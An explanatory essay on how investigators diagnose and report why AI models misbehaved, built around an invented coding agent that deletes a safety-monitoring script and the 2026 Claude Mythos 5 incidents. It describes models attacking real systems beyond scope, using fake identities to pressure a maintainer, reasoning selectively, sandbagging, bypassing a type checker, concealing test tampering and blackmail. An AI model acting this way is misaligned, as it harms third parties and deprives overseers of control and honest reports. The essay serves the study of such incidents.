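# One explanation or several: how to report why an AI model behaved as it did

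## Investigating why a model behaved as it did, and the forms a report can take

When an AI model does something harmful or suspicious, an investigator (a person, a team or another AI agent) has to find out why. The investigator reads the records, runs experiments on the model and writes a report for the model's overseers, who must decide what to do. The overseers may be a safety team, company board, outside auditor or regulator. Often the evidence fits more than one explanation. The investigator can then report only the most likely explanation, report several with a probability for each, or present the competing explanations and the evidence without probabilities.

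In an invented case, a software company asks a coding agent, a model that can edit files and run commands by itself, to cut the company's nightly build from forty minutes to ten. By morning the build takes nine minutes. The agent has also deleted a script that recorded its commands and sent them to the safety team.

The agent may have deleted the script out of confusion, mistaking it for clutter from an older build. The script also added six minutes to the build, so the agent may have removed it as a shortcut to reach the target, knowing that somebody had put it there for a purpose. Or it may have deleted the script because the script was a monitor, which would be deliberate evasion.

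Each explanation calls for a different remedy. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on a nearly identical case, argues that a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough if the model was confused. A model intent on subversion would find a way round the filter, so the company would need stronger and more expensive defences. If the model was taking a shortcut, the filter would save this script, but the agent would keep looking for easy ways to hit its targets until the developer changed what training rewards.

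Real models do arrive at the same outward failure in different ways. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested models on tasks that required them to stay faithful to source texts, and they often did not. Claude mostly argued in its written reasoning that the source was misinformation before departing from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it.

To tell the explanations apart, an investigator has to turn each into a hypothesis specific enough to predict what the model would do in different circumstances. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) judges explanations by this standard. For instance, if misleading parameter names caused a model's coding error, renaming the parameters should prevent it. If the agent that deleted the script was confused, it should leave the script alone once a header identifies the script as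 the safety monitor. If the agent was taking a shortcut, it should leave the script alone once the ten-minute target is removed. If it was evading oversight, it should have no reason to delete the script once the script records some other program instead.

### The usual rivals

Confusion, shortcuts and evasion are not the only possible explanations. The mildest explanation is usually that the model misread an instruction. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which DeepSeek R1 did worse than it could on mathematics problems after reading a document about the consequences of scoring too well. It often took the document as an order to underperform.

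A lack of ability can look the same from the outside. Another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was asked to improve a prompt and often cheated by copying the test answers into it. It stopped once it had to write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, and the investigators attributed the cheating to poor judgement.

Reckless pursuit of the task is different, because the model may detect the danger and continue anyway. Claude Mythos Preview sometimes finished jobs by aggressive means that its users would not have endorsed, and its developer, Anthropic, attributed this to an overzealous drive to complete the user's goals. The shortcut in the invented case is also an example of reckless pursuit.

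A model may also believe that the setting is simulated and that nothing it does has consequences. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested, and researchers often assume that it makes models behave better. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that the effect depends on what kind of test the model thinks it is in. Its Gemini model acted unethically less often when its reasoning described a trap or a safety evaluation, and more often when it described a puzzle or a role-play. The team had no direct evidence that these beliefs caused the behaviour, but thought it fairly likely.

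Some odd behavior comes from habits that training rewarded. Claude Opus 4.5 once invented web search results when testers gave it fake defamatory stories about Anthropic. The invention looked like deceit, but closer inspection showed that the model had taken the stories for a prompt injection (a hostile instruction hidden in material a model reads), which training had taught it to ignore.

The fault can also lie in the test environment. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several Claude models had attacked real systems during hacking exercises that a misconfiguration had left open to the internet. A single line in a prompt can also have a large effect. In one blackmail scenario, removing an instruction to consider what the situation implied for the model's "ability to continue pursuing your goals" cut Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86% to 18%.

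The remaining explanation is deliberate subversion, in which the model understands what its overseers want and acts to defeat them. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have tamer explanations, which makes it reasonable to start out sceptical of subversion. But the essay was written to show that tame explanations are common, so its ten cases are not a random sample. It also warns that a capable model with bad aims would choose actions it could plausibly deny.

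Investigators often sort these hypotheses into two categories from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). Misalignment means the model knew its action went against what its developer or user wanted, and did it anyway. A mistake means the model caused harm without realising it. Subversion is plainly misalignment and a misread instruction plainly a mistake, but recklessness could be either, depending on how much the model knew. Shah and colleagues also define knowledge broadly, counting even an "instinctive" bias from training. An overseer who learns only that an act was "misalignment" therefore still lacks the detail needed to choose a remedy.

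### When several explanations are true at once

Shah and colleagues say that their categories are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. The same is true of the seven explanations above. In the misconfigured exercises, for example, Anthropic found both recklessness and a bias in how the models interpreted the evidence that their targets were real.

Aditya and Gerson measured such a mixture in *Why did my model do that?* They asked the model Kimi K2.5 to polish a funding email for a company whose internal files showed that its main client used the product to surveil an ethnic minority. The model warned the investors in 65% of runs. The rate fell to 35% when the researchers removed the ethically troubling content from the files, and to about 3% only when they also removed several other possible motives. Some factors had no visible effect until the stronger ones were removed.

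They also separate motivating factors, which give the model a reason to act, from enabling factors, which lead it to act on a reason it already has. The absence of human review is an enabling factor. In the case of the deleted script, an unsupervised night shift could enable either a shortcut or an evasion, so listing it as a rival explanation to either would be a category error.

So a report that lists rival explanations should say whether they exclude one another. If they do, their probabilities must sum to one, and any combination, such as a vague instruction plus a shortcut, needs a separate entry. If they can be true together, each probability is assigned separately and the total can exceed one. Neither kind of probability measures how much a factor contributed. The fall from 65% to 35% describes the effect of one factor over many runs, not the probability that ethical concern drove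 the model in a particular run.

### Four sources of evidence

The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. Investigators usually read it first because it suggests explanations that nobody would guess from the act alone, but it may not state the model's real reasons. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied models that blackmailed a fictional executive who was about to shut them down, and found that sentences about self-preservation in the chain of thought had almost no effect on whether the models went through with the blackmail.

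The investigator next asks the model follow-up questions by cutting off the transcript (the record of what the model read, wrote and did) at some point and inserting a question. The answer sometimes contains things the chain of thought left out. The wording of the question affects the answer. Anthropic frequently got a different answer to "What's going on?" than to "Are you connected to the real internet?"

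Resampling means restarting the model from a point in the transcript, often after an edit, and counting how often it repeats the act. One restart proves little because a model can act differently each time on the same text, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes this randomness as a fundamental limit on reconstructing incidents. The edits can also mislead. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences into the reasoning, the blackmail rate barely changed, but sentences the model might have written itself at that point cut it much further, in some cases to zero.

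Interpretability tools read a network's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and translate them into words or scores. These translations can include made-up details. Karvonen and colleagues found that AI agents given such tools predicted the effects of prompt edits no better than agents that had only read the transcript. The researchers advise treating causal claims from the tools as only suggestive.

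Anthropic's investigators say they trust the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most practice in interpreting them. But both depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly, which is in doubt when the hypothesis is deception. Resampling and activation readings do not depend on the model's account. Researchers cannot check their conclusions about a model's motives against a known answer, so *Model Incrimination*, a paper from the young field of model forensics, takes agreement between independent experiments as its standard of proof.

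### From evidence to weights

Bayes' rule is the standard way to turn evidence into probabilities. Suppose the investigator of the deleted script has narrowed the explanations to confusion and evasion. She gives confusion a probability of 90% and evasion 10%, based on earlier cases of agents that deleted files they should have kept. These are her priors, the probabilities she holds before considering the evidence from this case.

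She then finds in the log that the agent opened the script and read it before deleting it. An evading agent, she judges, would do this 80% of the time, and a confused one, sweeping out what it took for clutter, 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 80 to 20, or 4: the evidence is four times more probable under evasion than under confusion. To get the posterior weight of evasion, its probability after the evidence, she multiplies its prior by the probability of the evidence under it, and divides by the sum of the same product for every hypothesis:

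$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.08}{0.26} \approx 0.31$$

The evidence has raised the probability of evasion from 10% to about 31% and lowered that of confusion to 69%, so confusion is still the more likely explanation.

A colleague who accepts the likelihood ratio but starts from even odds ends at 80% for evasion, while one who starts at one in a hundred ends just below 4%. They can't settle this disagreement from the log, because it comes from the probabilities they assigned before reading it.

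The sum also assumes that one of the two hypotheses is true. If a colleague's clean-up tool had instructed the agent to delete the file, both hypotheses would be wrong, but their weights would still add up to one. Including a catch-all hypothesis, "something not on this list", with its own weight guards against this. It is awkward to calculate with, because it is hard to say how probable a piece of evidence would be under an unspecified explanation.

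### Three forms of report, and who reads them

In a report with one explanation, the coding agent's overseers would read that the agent mistook the monitor for clutter. The investigator may add supporting evidence and caveats, but the overseers receive only one account to act on.

A ranked list gives the posterior probability of each hypothesis, such as 55% for confusion, 25% for a shortcut, 12% for evasion and 8% for something else. The investigator has to supply priors to reach these figures. They can be checked for calibration, meaning that hypotheses given a 55% probability should turn out true about 55% of the time, but only over many reports and only where the truth later becomes known.

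The remaining form lists the rival explanations and the evidence for and against each, but gives no posterior weights. It can still include likelihood ratios. For example, the investigator could write that reading the script first was four times more probable under evasion than under confusion. The overseers then apply their own priors, whether or not they notice.

Published reports do not always fit one form. In its *Incident Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents under test had acted against real people and organisations in July 2026. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the researchers were not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", or how far it believed the scenario was fictional. That statement leaves a central question open without weighing the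 possible answers. Nobody appears to have compared the three forms by testing them on people who oversee AI models, so much of the evidence about them has to come from medicine, intelligence analysis, forensics and psychology.

Readers want different things from a report. A safety team needs to know whether the model was confused or taking a shortcut so that it can choose a fix. A company's leadership decides whether the model stays in use, with what restrictions, and how much staff and computing power the safety work gets. For those decisions, which harmless explanation is right may matter much less than whether evasion stands at 2% or 30%. Outside auditors check the developer's account. METR, an independent evaluation group, has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the hacking incidents with access to transcripts and staff. Regulators and rival developers also have reason to read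 the report, because *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that a company explain why serious misalignment in another company's model should not be expected in its own.

The same paper recommends a low threshold for reporting misbehaviour, so that warning signs surface before anyone has confirmed misalignment. Overseers who follow that advice will have to act on many incidents whose cause is still in dispute.

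## The Claude Mythos 5 incidents of 2026, whose first explanation was withdrawn

In 2026, Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic deployed that June, attacked real people and companies during hacking exercises that should have stayed inside simulated networks. This happened in two sets of tests, one for Anthropic and one for AISI. Between 30 July and 23 October, the two organisations published five reports on why it happened. Anthropic withdrew the first report's explanation after six weeks.

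### The July explanation

The exercises were "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In Anthropic's tests, the model was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that was installed on 15 outside systems, all probably belonging to security firms that scan for such packages. An internal research model had broken into a third party's system, and Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's.

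Anthropic called the incidents "closer to operational failures" and wrote that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they mistook those targets for part of the simulation. On this reading, the fault lay mainly in the test environment. The evidence was the chain of thought, in which Claude regularly called the real internet a simulation.

This report gave one explanation, which Anthropic had hedged with "appeared". The hedge was easy to overlook, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) left it out, telling readers that Mythos 5 had uploaded the package "believing it was part of a simulation". A month later, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic was still analysing the incidents in depth.

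### The experiments behind the reversal

Anthropic withdrew the July explanation on 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and reporting deadlines can create the same pressure. It now attributed the attacks to two forms of misalignment, recklessness and biased reasoning. In biased reasoning, a model reads the evidence selectively to justify what it is doing.

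The investigators first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. They took each tool output from the incident (the text that came back after one of the model's actions), showed it on its own to a fresh instance of Mythos 5, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The fresh instances judged 79% of the outputs to be real. In the original chain of thought, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It had described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions and had not addressed the question in the other 27%.

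The two figures are not fully comparable, because the fresh instances had to give an answer, while the original model commented only when it chose to. The original model had also read a prompt that ruled out internet access, so it had a legitimate reason to be sceptical at first. But its scepticism should have weakened as contrary evidence accumulated, and instead its answers became more sceptical. Anthropic paused the transcript at different points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the upload, the model acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. That fell to about 15% by action 250, and to near zero by the time the model published the package, around action 1,400.

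The July explanation also implied that Mythos 5 would hold back when the target started to look real, since it supposedly attacked only because it thought the target was fake. The investigators restarted the model from two points, one where it was only exploring and another just before it committed to the upload. They edited the preceding output to make the surroundings look more real or more fake, and let the model continue for five turns. From the later point, signs that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but its actions hardly changed. It acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs whichever evidence it saw, and from the earlier point in 74% to 89%. In one run it wrote "proceeding regardless" after noting that the site looked either real or like a very complete simulation.

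A blunter intervention did work, which was to add one line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. With that line added, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A model with no concern for real victims would have had little reason to change its behavior. The results fit a model that continues as long as it can still interpret the evidence to mean that the target is fake.

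Anthropic also suspected that Mythos 5 kept going partly because it had already started. To test this, the investigators inserted a user message reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model had read, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. When one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, it stopped in 55%, with two turns in 45% and with three in 40%. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic called this a momentum effect and thought it might have contributed to the bias. Momentum could also be an alternative explanation to the bias, since a model that tends to continue what it is doing could keep going even if it read the evidence fairly.

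### Self-deception or dishonesty

These experiments do not settle whether Mythos 5 had misled itself or was misstating what it knew. To look for signs of misstatement, Anthropic asked the model why it was carrying on when it admitted some chance of real harm. In 56% of cases it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated, and in 7% it stopped or narrowed its actions. At one point it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%, perhaps less. Anthropic reasoned that when two answers contradict each other, at least one cannot be an honest report of belief.

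The model also admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic did not consider the effect large.

Activation readings provided further evidence, which Anthropic called inconclusive on its own. In 44 of the 234 actions where the chain of thought referred to a simulation, a reading described the surroundings as real. Other readings described the model as building a justification for continuing. Anthropic pointed out that the model was then writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so the readings may just have described that text.

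Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, but doubted that the model's stated confidence was entirely genuine. It also found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task or of attempts to evade oversight. It gave no probabilities for these findings. Instead, it rated each transcript on a colour scale from red to green, according to how worrying the investigators found it, and used phrases such as "weakly suggests" for less certain findings. Anthropic therefore gave a single diagnosis in two parts, and discussed the main rival explanation, subversion, without estimating how likely it was. Anyone who wanted to add probabilities would have to take into account that most of the experiments on Mythos 5 reuse one transcript, which makes it easy to count the same evidence twice.

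If the model did not know it was slanting the evidence, its behaviour counts as misalignment only under Shah and colleagues' broad definition of knowledge.

The reasoning that persuaded Anthropic's investigators in July also led one of the company's automated monitors to flag far fewer actions. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript when the chain of thought was included, and about 50% when it was removed.

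### The other models had different reasons

The July report had given one explanation for several models, but the September experiments found differences between them. Claude Opus 4.7 had not thought its target was fake. When asked at various points in the transcript whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time, and 75% of the time it also said it had authorisation. It assumed the company had made an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise.

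Edits to the transcript supported this account. In unedited replays, Opus 4.7 acted against the company's site 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company had existed for years lowered the rate only to 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, and nearly all the remaining activity was reading rather than tampering. A firmer note from the user stopped the activity altogether. An overseer who relied on the July explanation would have tried to make real targets look more real, which made almost no difference to Opus 4.7's behavior.

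For the internal research model, belief did seem to matter. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and much later recognised a real company and stopped. Replays from that point suggest the stop was lucky, because the model backed off in only 5.5% of them. It backed off every time when the investigators began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated. It would also have given up if offered a way to end a broken task without penalty. When the investigators added a command for this, the model used it in every replay from the point where its assigned target went offline.

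In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally broken its own target and tried to abandon the task eight times, but another misconfiguration prevented this. It then attacked a third party. In its reasoning, the model never described the environment as simulated, and it treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise. Anthropic has examined this case only briefly.

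### The search for a root cause

Anthropic tried to explain both individual acts and why Mythos 5 tended to act that way. The most obvious possible cause of the tendency was reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, but the habit did not grow during that stage. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in 3.4% of training episodes early on and 2.0% late. If slanting the evidence had helped Mythos 5 finish tasks, training would have strengthened the habit.

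A narrower habit more closely resembled the incident. In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 excused a reckless or dishonest act on the grounds that the website or application was only simulated, which was true in training. Anthropic thinks its models may have learned to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, but this habit also became rarer as training went on.

A more promising explanation involved training tasks that Anthropic had left out. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic released the version without these tasks because employees found it more usable and there was weak evidence that the tasks made a model lazy. Investigators later took a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and continued its training with more tasks of this kind. They scored both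 models for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, and the copy averaged about 2.8 while the released model averaged about 4.1. Anthropic concluded that leaving the tasks out had been a mistake and had probably contributed to the incidents, but it found no single root cause.

Biased reasoning is very unlikely to be the full explanation. Several older Claude models scored worse than Mythos 5 on the same scale, yet in a simulated re-creation of the exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 39% for the next worst model. Anthropic does not fully understand why the problem was so severe in Mythos 5.

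### AISI's August report

AISI had a separate incident in late July. It had deliberately given the models internet access to measure everything they could do. It ran 122 tests on seven models, and in 10 of the tests a model acted against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

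In its report of 4 August, AISI gave a single motive for the model's actions, which was to complete its task. It left open what the model believed about its surroundings, describing the evidence as "a mixed picture". It also listed contributing factors, among them the model's persistence, the open connection, the lack of purpose-built monitoring and the absence of any specific instruction against using the internet in this way. Most of these are enabling factors rather than rival explanations, and AISI did not say how much each contributed.

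AISI did check one of the factors against the record. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the model to believe that no solution existed within the rules, which might have pushed it to break them. But the model also broke the rules in some runs where it had the instructions it needed, so AISI concluded that the faulty prompts could not fully explain the behaviour.

AISI had not taken a position on what the model believed, so it had nothing to withdraw when more evidence came in. But its readers had to decide how far to trust the model without knowing which answer the investigators thought more likely.

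### The two analyses of 23 October

Anthropic and AISI shared findings during the autumn and published separate analyses of AISI's incident on the same day. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concentrates on the attack on the open-source project. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic replayed the run many times without a real connection, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points. When the investigators edited its earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people, it began the attack in 13%. The model was much harder to stop once the attack was under way. It stopped unprompted in 2% of replays from the middle or late stages, and in 5% when the edited transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic again suggested momentum as an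 explanation. It also called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The main experiment in AISI's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), used compaction, in which software replaces the older part of a long transcript with a summary so that the model can keep working. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. The summary described real people as "personas", which could itself have misled the model, so they replaced such words with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. For each version, they either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer.

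After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications. When the investigators added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 samples.

Warnings about real people cut the attack rate from 83% to 13% in Anthropic's analysis but had no effect in AISI's, probably because of timing. Anthropic's successful edits came before the attack began, while AISI's came in the middle of it, where Anthropic's edits barely worked either. The kind of edit may also matter, since Anthropic changed the model's own reasoning and AISI changed a summary of the facts.

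Järviniemi and colleagues proposed that Mythos 5 "likely engages in a form of 'motivated reasoning'", meaning that it reached conclusions because those conclusions would let it finish the task. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's responses, was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such files too. All the clearly bad arguments pointed towards a simulation. Less capable Claude models used them less than Mythos 5 did, so lack of ability was a poor explanation.

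The one-sidedness of the errors is weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainer was real, so most of an honestly confused model's bad arguments would also favor simulation. A better test would be a case where the task is easier if the target is real, to see whether the errors then favor that conclusion.

A different check avoids part of this problem. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. To see whether it had learned anything to justify this, the investigators gave another model, Claude Opus 5, the tool outputs without Mythos 5's reasoning. They asked it only for a likelihood ratio, expressed in words, for whether the outputs favoured a link between the maintainer and the exercise or counted against one. Opus 5 judged that the evidence counted against a link in 18 of 25 runs, was neutral in 6 and favoured a link in 1. Mythos 5 had therefore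 become more confident in its claim even though the evidence mostly counted against it.

AISI applied this method to the model's surroundings but not to its motives. It offered motivated reasoning as the likely explanation, without giving a number. It also named a second problem, that Mythos 5's safety training might carry over to direct questions better than to long, difficult tasks. Both could be true. AISI also suspected that training had favoured convenient conclusions, but called its evidence relatively indirect because it had no access to the training data. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports AISI's further caution that the reasoning may have caused the attack or merely justified a strategy the model was already following.

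### Why newer models behaved better

Both organisations found that Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often. Bot Mutiny reported that the newer models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time in Anthropic's October replays. AISI built 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 1%, Claude Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none.

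XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the disagreement over why the newer models were careful. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI cannot rule out that the models were careful because they recognised a test. The difference matters to an overseer because an improvement that depends on recognising tests could disappear when the model does real work.

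Anthropic's best evidence is an experiment in which the half-trained copy of Mythos 5 reasoned with less bias after extra training tasks. The experiment changed the training and compared the results directly. But the scores come from simulated scenarios, so the extra tasks might also have made the copy better at spotting a test.

AISI's evidence is a correlation. In its challenges, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. An investigator could look only at runs in which a newer model voices no suspicion, but a model's silence doesn't reliably show that it suspects nothing. When AISI asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, the model said it was an alignment test 45% of the time, although the question itself may have prompted the idea.

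A model that suspects a scenario isn't real can also behave worse, as Google DeepMind's Gemini seemed to when it mistook a test for a puzzle or a role-play. In Anthropic's September re-creation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly a third of runs, always after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. In AISI's challenges, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra usually reasoned that its tool outputs were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore warn that simulated tests can overstate a model's misconduct as well as understate it.

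Evaluation awareness and better training could each account for part of the improvement. Neither organisation estimated how much each contributed, or the probability that each contributed at all.

AISI ran the test and Anthropic trained the model, so each had a stake in how the incident was explained. METR, which did neither, has an agreement with Anthropic that covers the four earlier incidents and transcripts from outside their period. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. When AISI published on 23 October, it was also giving METR transcripts and access for an independent review of the AISI incident.

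## The case for reporting one explanation

There is a good case for reporting one explanation, even though Anthropic had to withdraw a single explanation after six weeks. Overseers have to act, and a report that commits to one explanation gives them something definite to act on and a claim that later tests can prove wrong.

Much of the support for reporting one explanation comes from model forensics, the field that investigates why models act as they do. Its researchers want to determine whether a model's behavior came from misalignment or a mistake, but they do not argue against listing rival explanations.

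### A response needs a diagnosis

In the invented case of the deleted script, the company could hold destructive commands for approval, build defences against a hostile agent, or change what training rewards. If the investigator reports three explanations, the company must either adopt all three remedies or choose an explanation itself. The investigator should choose, because she knows the evidence far better than the people at the company do.

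*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes the investigator's role as advisory and presents forensics as a way to help answer practical questions. Overseers need to know which fix will be enough, whether the model has goals that will lead it to do worse things, and whether the behaviour is a stable disposition or a quirk of one setting.

However, a less likely explanation may be the one to prepare for. In the earlier calculation, the probabilities given the log were 69% for confusion and 31% for evasion. If the report gave only confusion, the company might install the filter and do nothing more, despite a nearly one-in-three chance that the agent was working against the company.

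Some measures also need no diagnosis. The company can restore the script and remove the agent's permission to delete files the same morning, whatever the motive was. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of an agent that leaks a user's data after reading malicious instructions on a web page. Better screening of the agent's inputs and blocking known malicious sites would both help, and nobody has to decide which weakness was the real cause before fixing both.

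### A claim that can fail

An investigator who reports that the coding agent was confused is also predicting that the agent will leave the script alone once a header identifies it as the safety monitor. If the agent deletes it again, her readers can see that she was wrong. If she had listed confusion, a shortcut and evasion as possible explanations, almost any result would have been compatible with her report. Anthropic's July explanation was at least specific enough for a test to contradict it.

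Philosophers use the term "inference to the best explanation" for this kind of reasoning, in which we accept the hypothesis that would, if true, best account for the evidence. Bas van Fraassen raised a well-known objection, that the best explanation anyone has thought of may only be the best of a bad lot.

The two-step model forensics protocol in *Model Incrimination* reduces this risk. Researchers first collect hypotheses from the chain of thought, then change the prompt or the environment and check whether the model's behaviour changes as each hypothesis predicts. The experiments should be independent, meaning that no single flaw could produce the same wrong answer in all of them.

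Aditya and Gerson used these methods on DeepSeek R1. They asked the model to take a simple maths test and report anything suspicious about it. The files included a note in which an earlier instance of the same model admitted to replacing the real questions with easy ones, so that nobody could properly assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs.

One possibility was that R1 didn't realise the question covered the note. But when the researchers rewrote the note so that the earlier instance had tampered with the test for fun, R1 concealed the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs. Another was that R1 objected to weapons work, but then it should also have protected a human who tampered with the test for the same reason. When the note described a whistleblowing developer instead, concealment fell to 7.4%.

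The chain of thought had suggested a stranger motive, as R1 often reasoned that it was the same model as the note's author and that "we must be consistent with the previous instance's actions". Greater trust in its own note than in a developer's could also have explained the results, but R1 expressed doubt about the two notes at similar rates, 12.2% for its own and 16.6% for the developer's. When the researchers repeatedly removed sentences about the earlier instance from R1's reasoning, concealment fell from 46.9% to 33.0%.

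Consistency with its earlier self is a good single explanation of R1's behaviour, although the 33.0% suggests it may be incomplete. Aditya and Gerson arrived at it by considering several explanations and finding experiments for which these predicted different results. An investigator who lists several hypotheses can also commit to claims that could fail, as long as each hypothesis comes with a prediction. The need for such claims is therefore a reason to write specific hypotheses, but only a weak reason to report just one.

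### Kimi K2 Thinking and the type checker

A second investigation shows how close the method can get to a single verdict. Researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking to set up a type checker, a program that finds places where code uses the wrong kind of data. The checker had to run before every commit, the step that records a change in a project's history. Kimi also had to add a small marker file and commit it.

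The code was already full of type errors, so the new checker blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix all the errors or violate its instructions by bypassing the checker. It bypassed the checker in 13% of runs.

Kimi's chain of thought suggested laziness. Kimi often remarked that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, and it sometimes argued that its own approach was more proper than the user's. If Kimi was avoiding work, it should have evaded the checker less often when there were fewer errors to fix. When the researchers reduced the number of errors, the evasion rate fell smoothly.

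The rival hypothesis was that Kimi had misunderstood the task and thought it was supposed to leave the errors alone. If so, it should sometimes have recommended leaving them when the researchers described the situation to it in the third person, but it never did. The researchers concluded that Kimi had a real disposition to choose the easier course.

They still had to establish whether Kimi knew that the developer would disapprove, since without that knowledge the workaround would not count as misalignment. They reasoned that a model that knew would try to hide the workaround. So they let Kimi choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the workaround, and a broad one, which would catch it. Kimi chose the narrow review no more often when it had cheated than when it had fixed the errors.

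This result is weaker evidence of innocence than it looks. Kimi may have suspected a test or found the choice confusing. It may also have known that it was cheating and been unwilling to hide it. If, for example, a model that knew it was cheating covered it up only 30% of the time, it would leave no sign of a cover-up 70% of the time, compared with 100% for a model that did not know. The likelihood ratio in favour of innocence would be 100 to 70, or about 1.4, which would hardly change anyone's mind.

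*If we had a misalignment warning shot* advises investigators to change their minds very little when a predicted effect fails to appear, unless they have good reason to think the experiment would have detected it. The researchers studying Kimi could run the same test on a model instructed to hide its shortcuts. If that model did not choose the narrow review either, the test would be useless.

The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but that they "could easily be wrong". They had one explanation of why Kimi evaded the checker, but had not settled whether it knew better. A developer could use that explanation to change what training rewards, but an overseer could not yet use it to decide whether the behavior was misalignment or a mistake.

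Teams investigating real incidents will often have less to work with than these researchers, who designed the task themselves and could repeat it. To replay an incident, an investigator needs at least the saved transcript and a copy of the files as they were at the time. Even then, the replay may not be exact if the model was using live outside services.

Some behaviour may not fit under either misalignment or mistake. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes a pattern of current misbehaviour to "subconscious" drives and rules of thumb, combined with motivated reasoning. The essay does not treat this as intentional sabotage, but does consider it a serious problem that would eventually be catastrophic if nobody solved it. An investigator who had to call such behaviour a plot or an accident would mislead the overseers with either answer.

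### The comfortable explanation

Developers usually investigate their own models, and a harmless explanation suits them better. The possibility that a model was confused is hard to rule out completely, so it can stay on a list of explanations through any number of experiments. Company leaders can then act as if the model was confused while describing the matter as unresolved. A researcher involved in a continuing dispute over similar behaviour in OpenAI's o3 commented on Aditya and Gerson's post that "the model is confused" is an "extremely frequent objection" to such evidence. If developers had to name one explanation, they would have to either reject confusion or stake their reputation on it.

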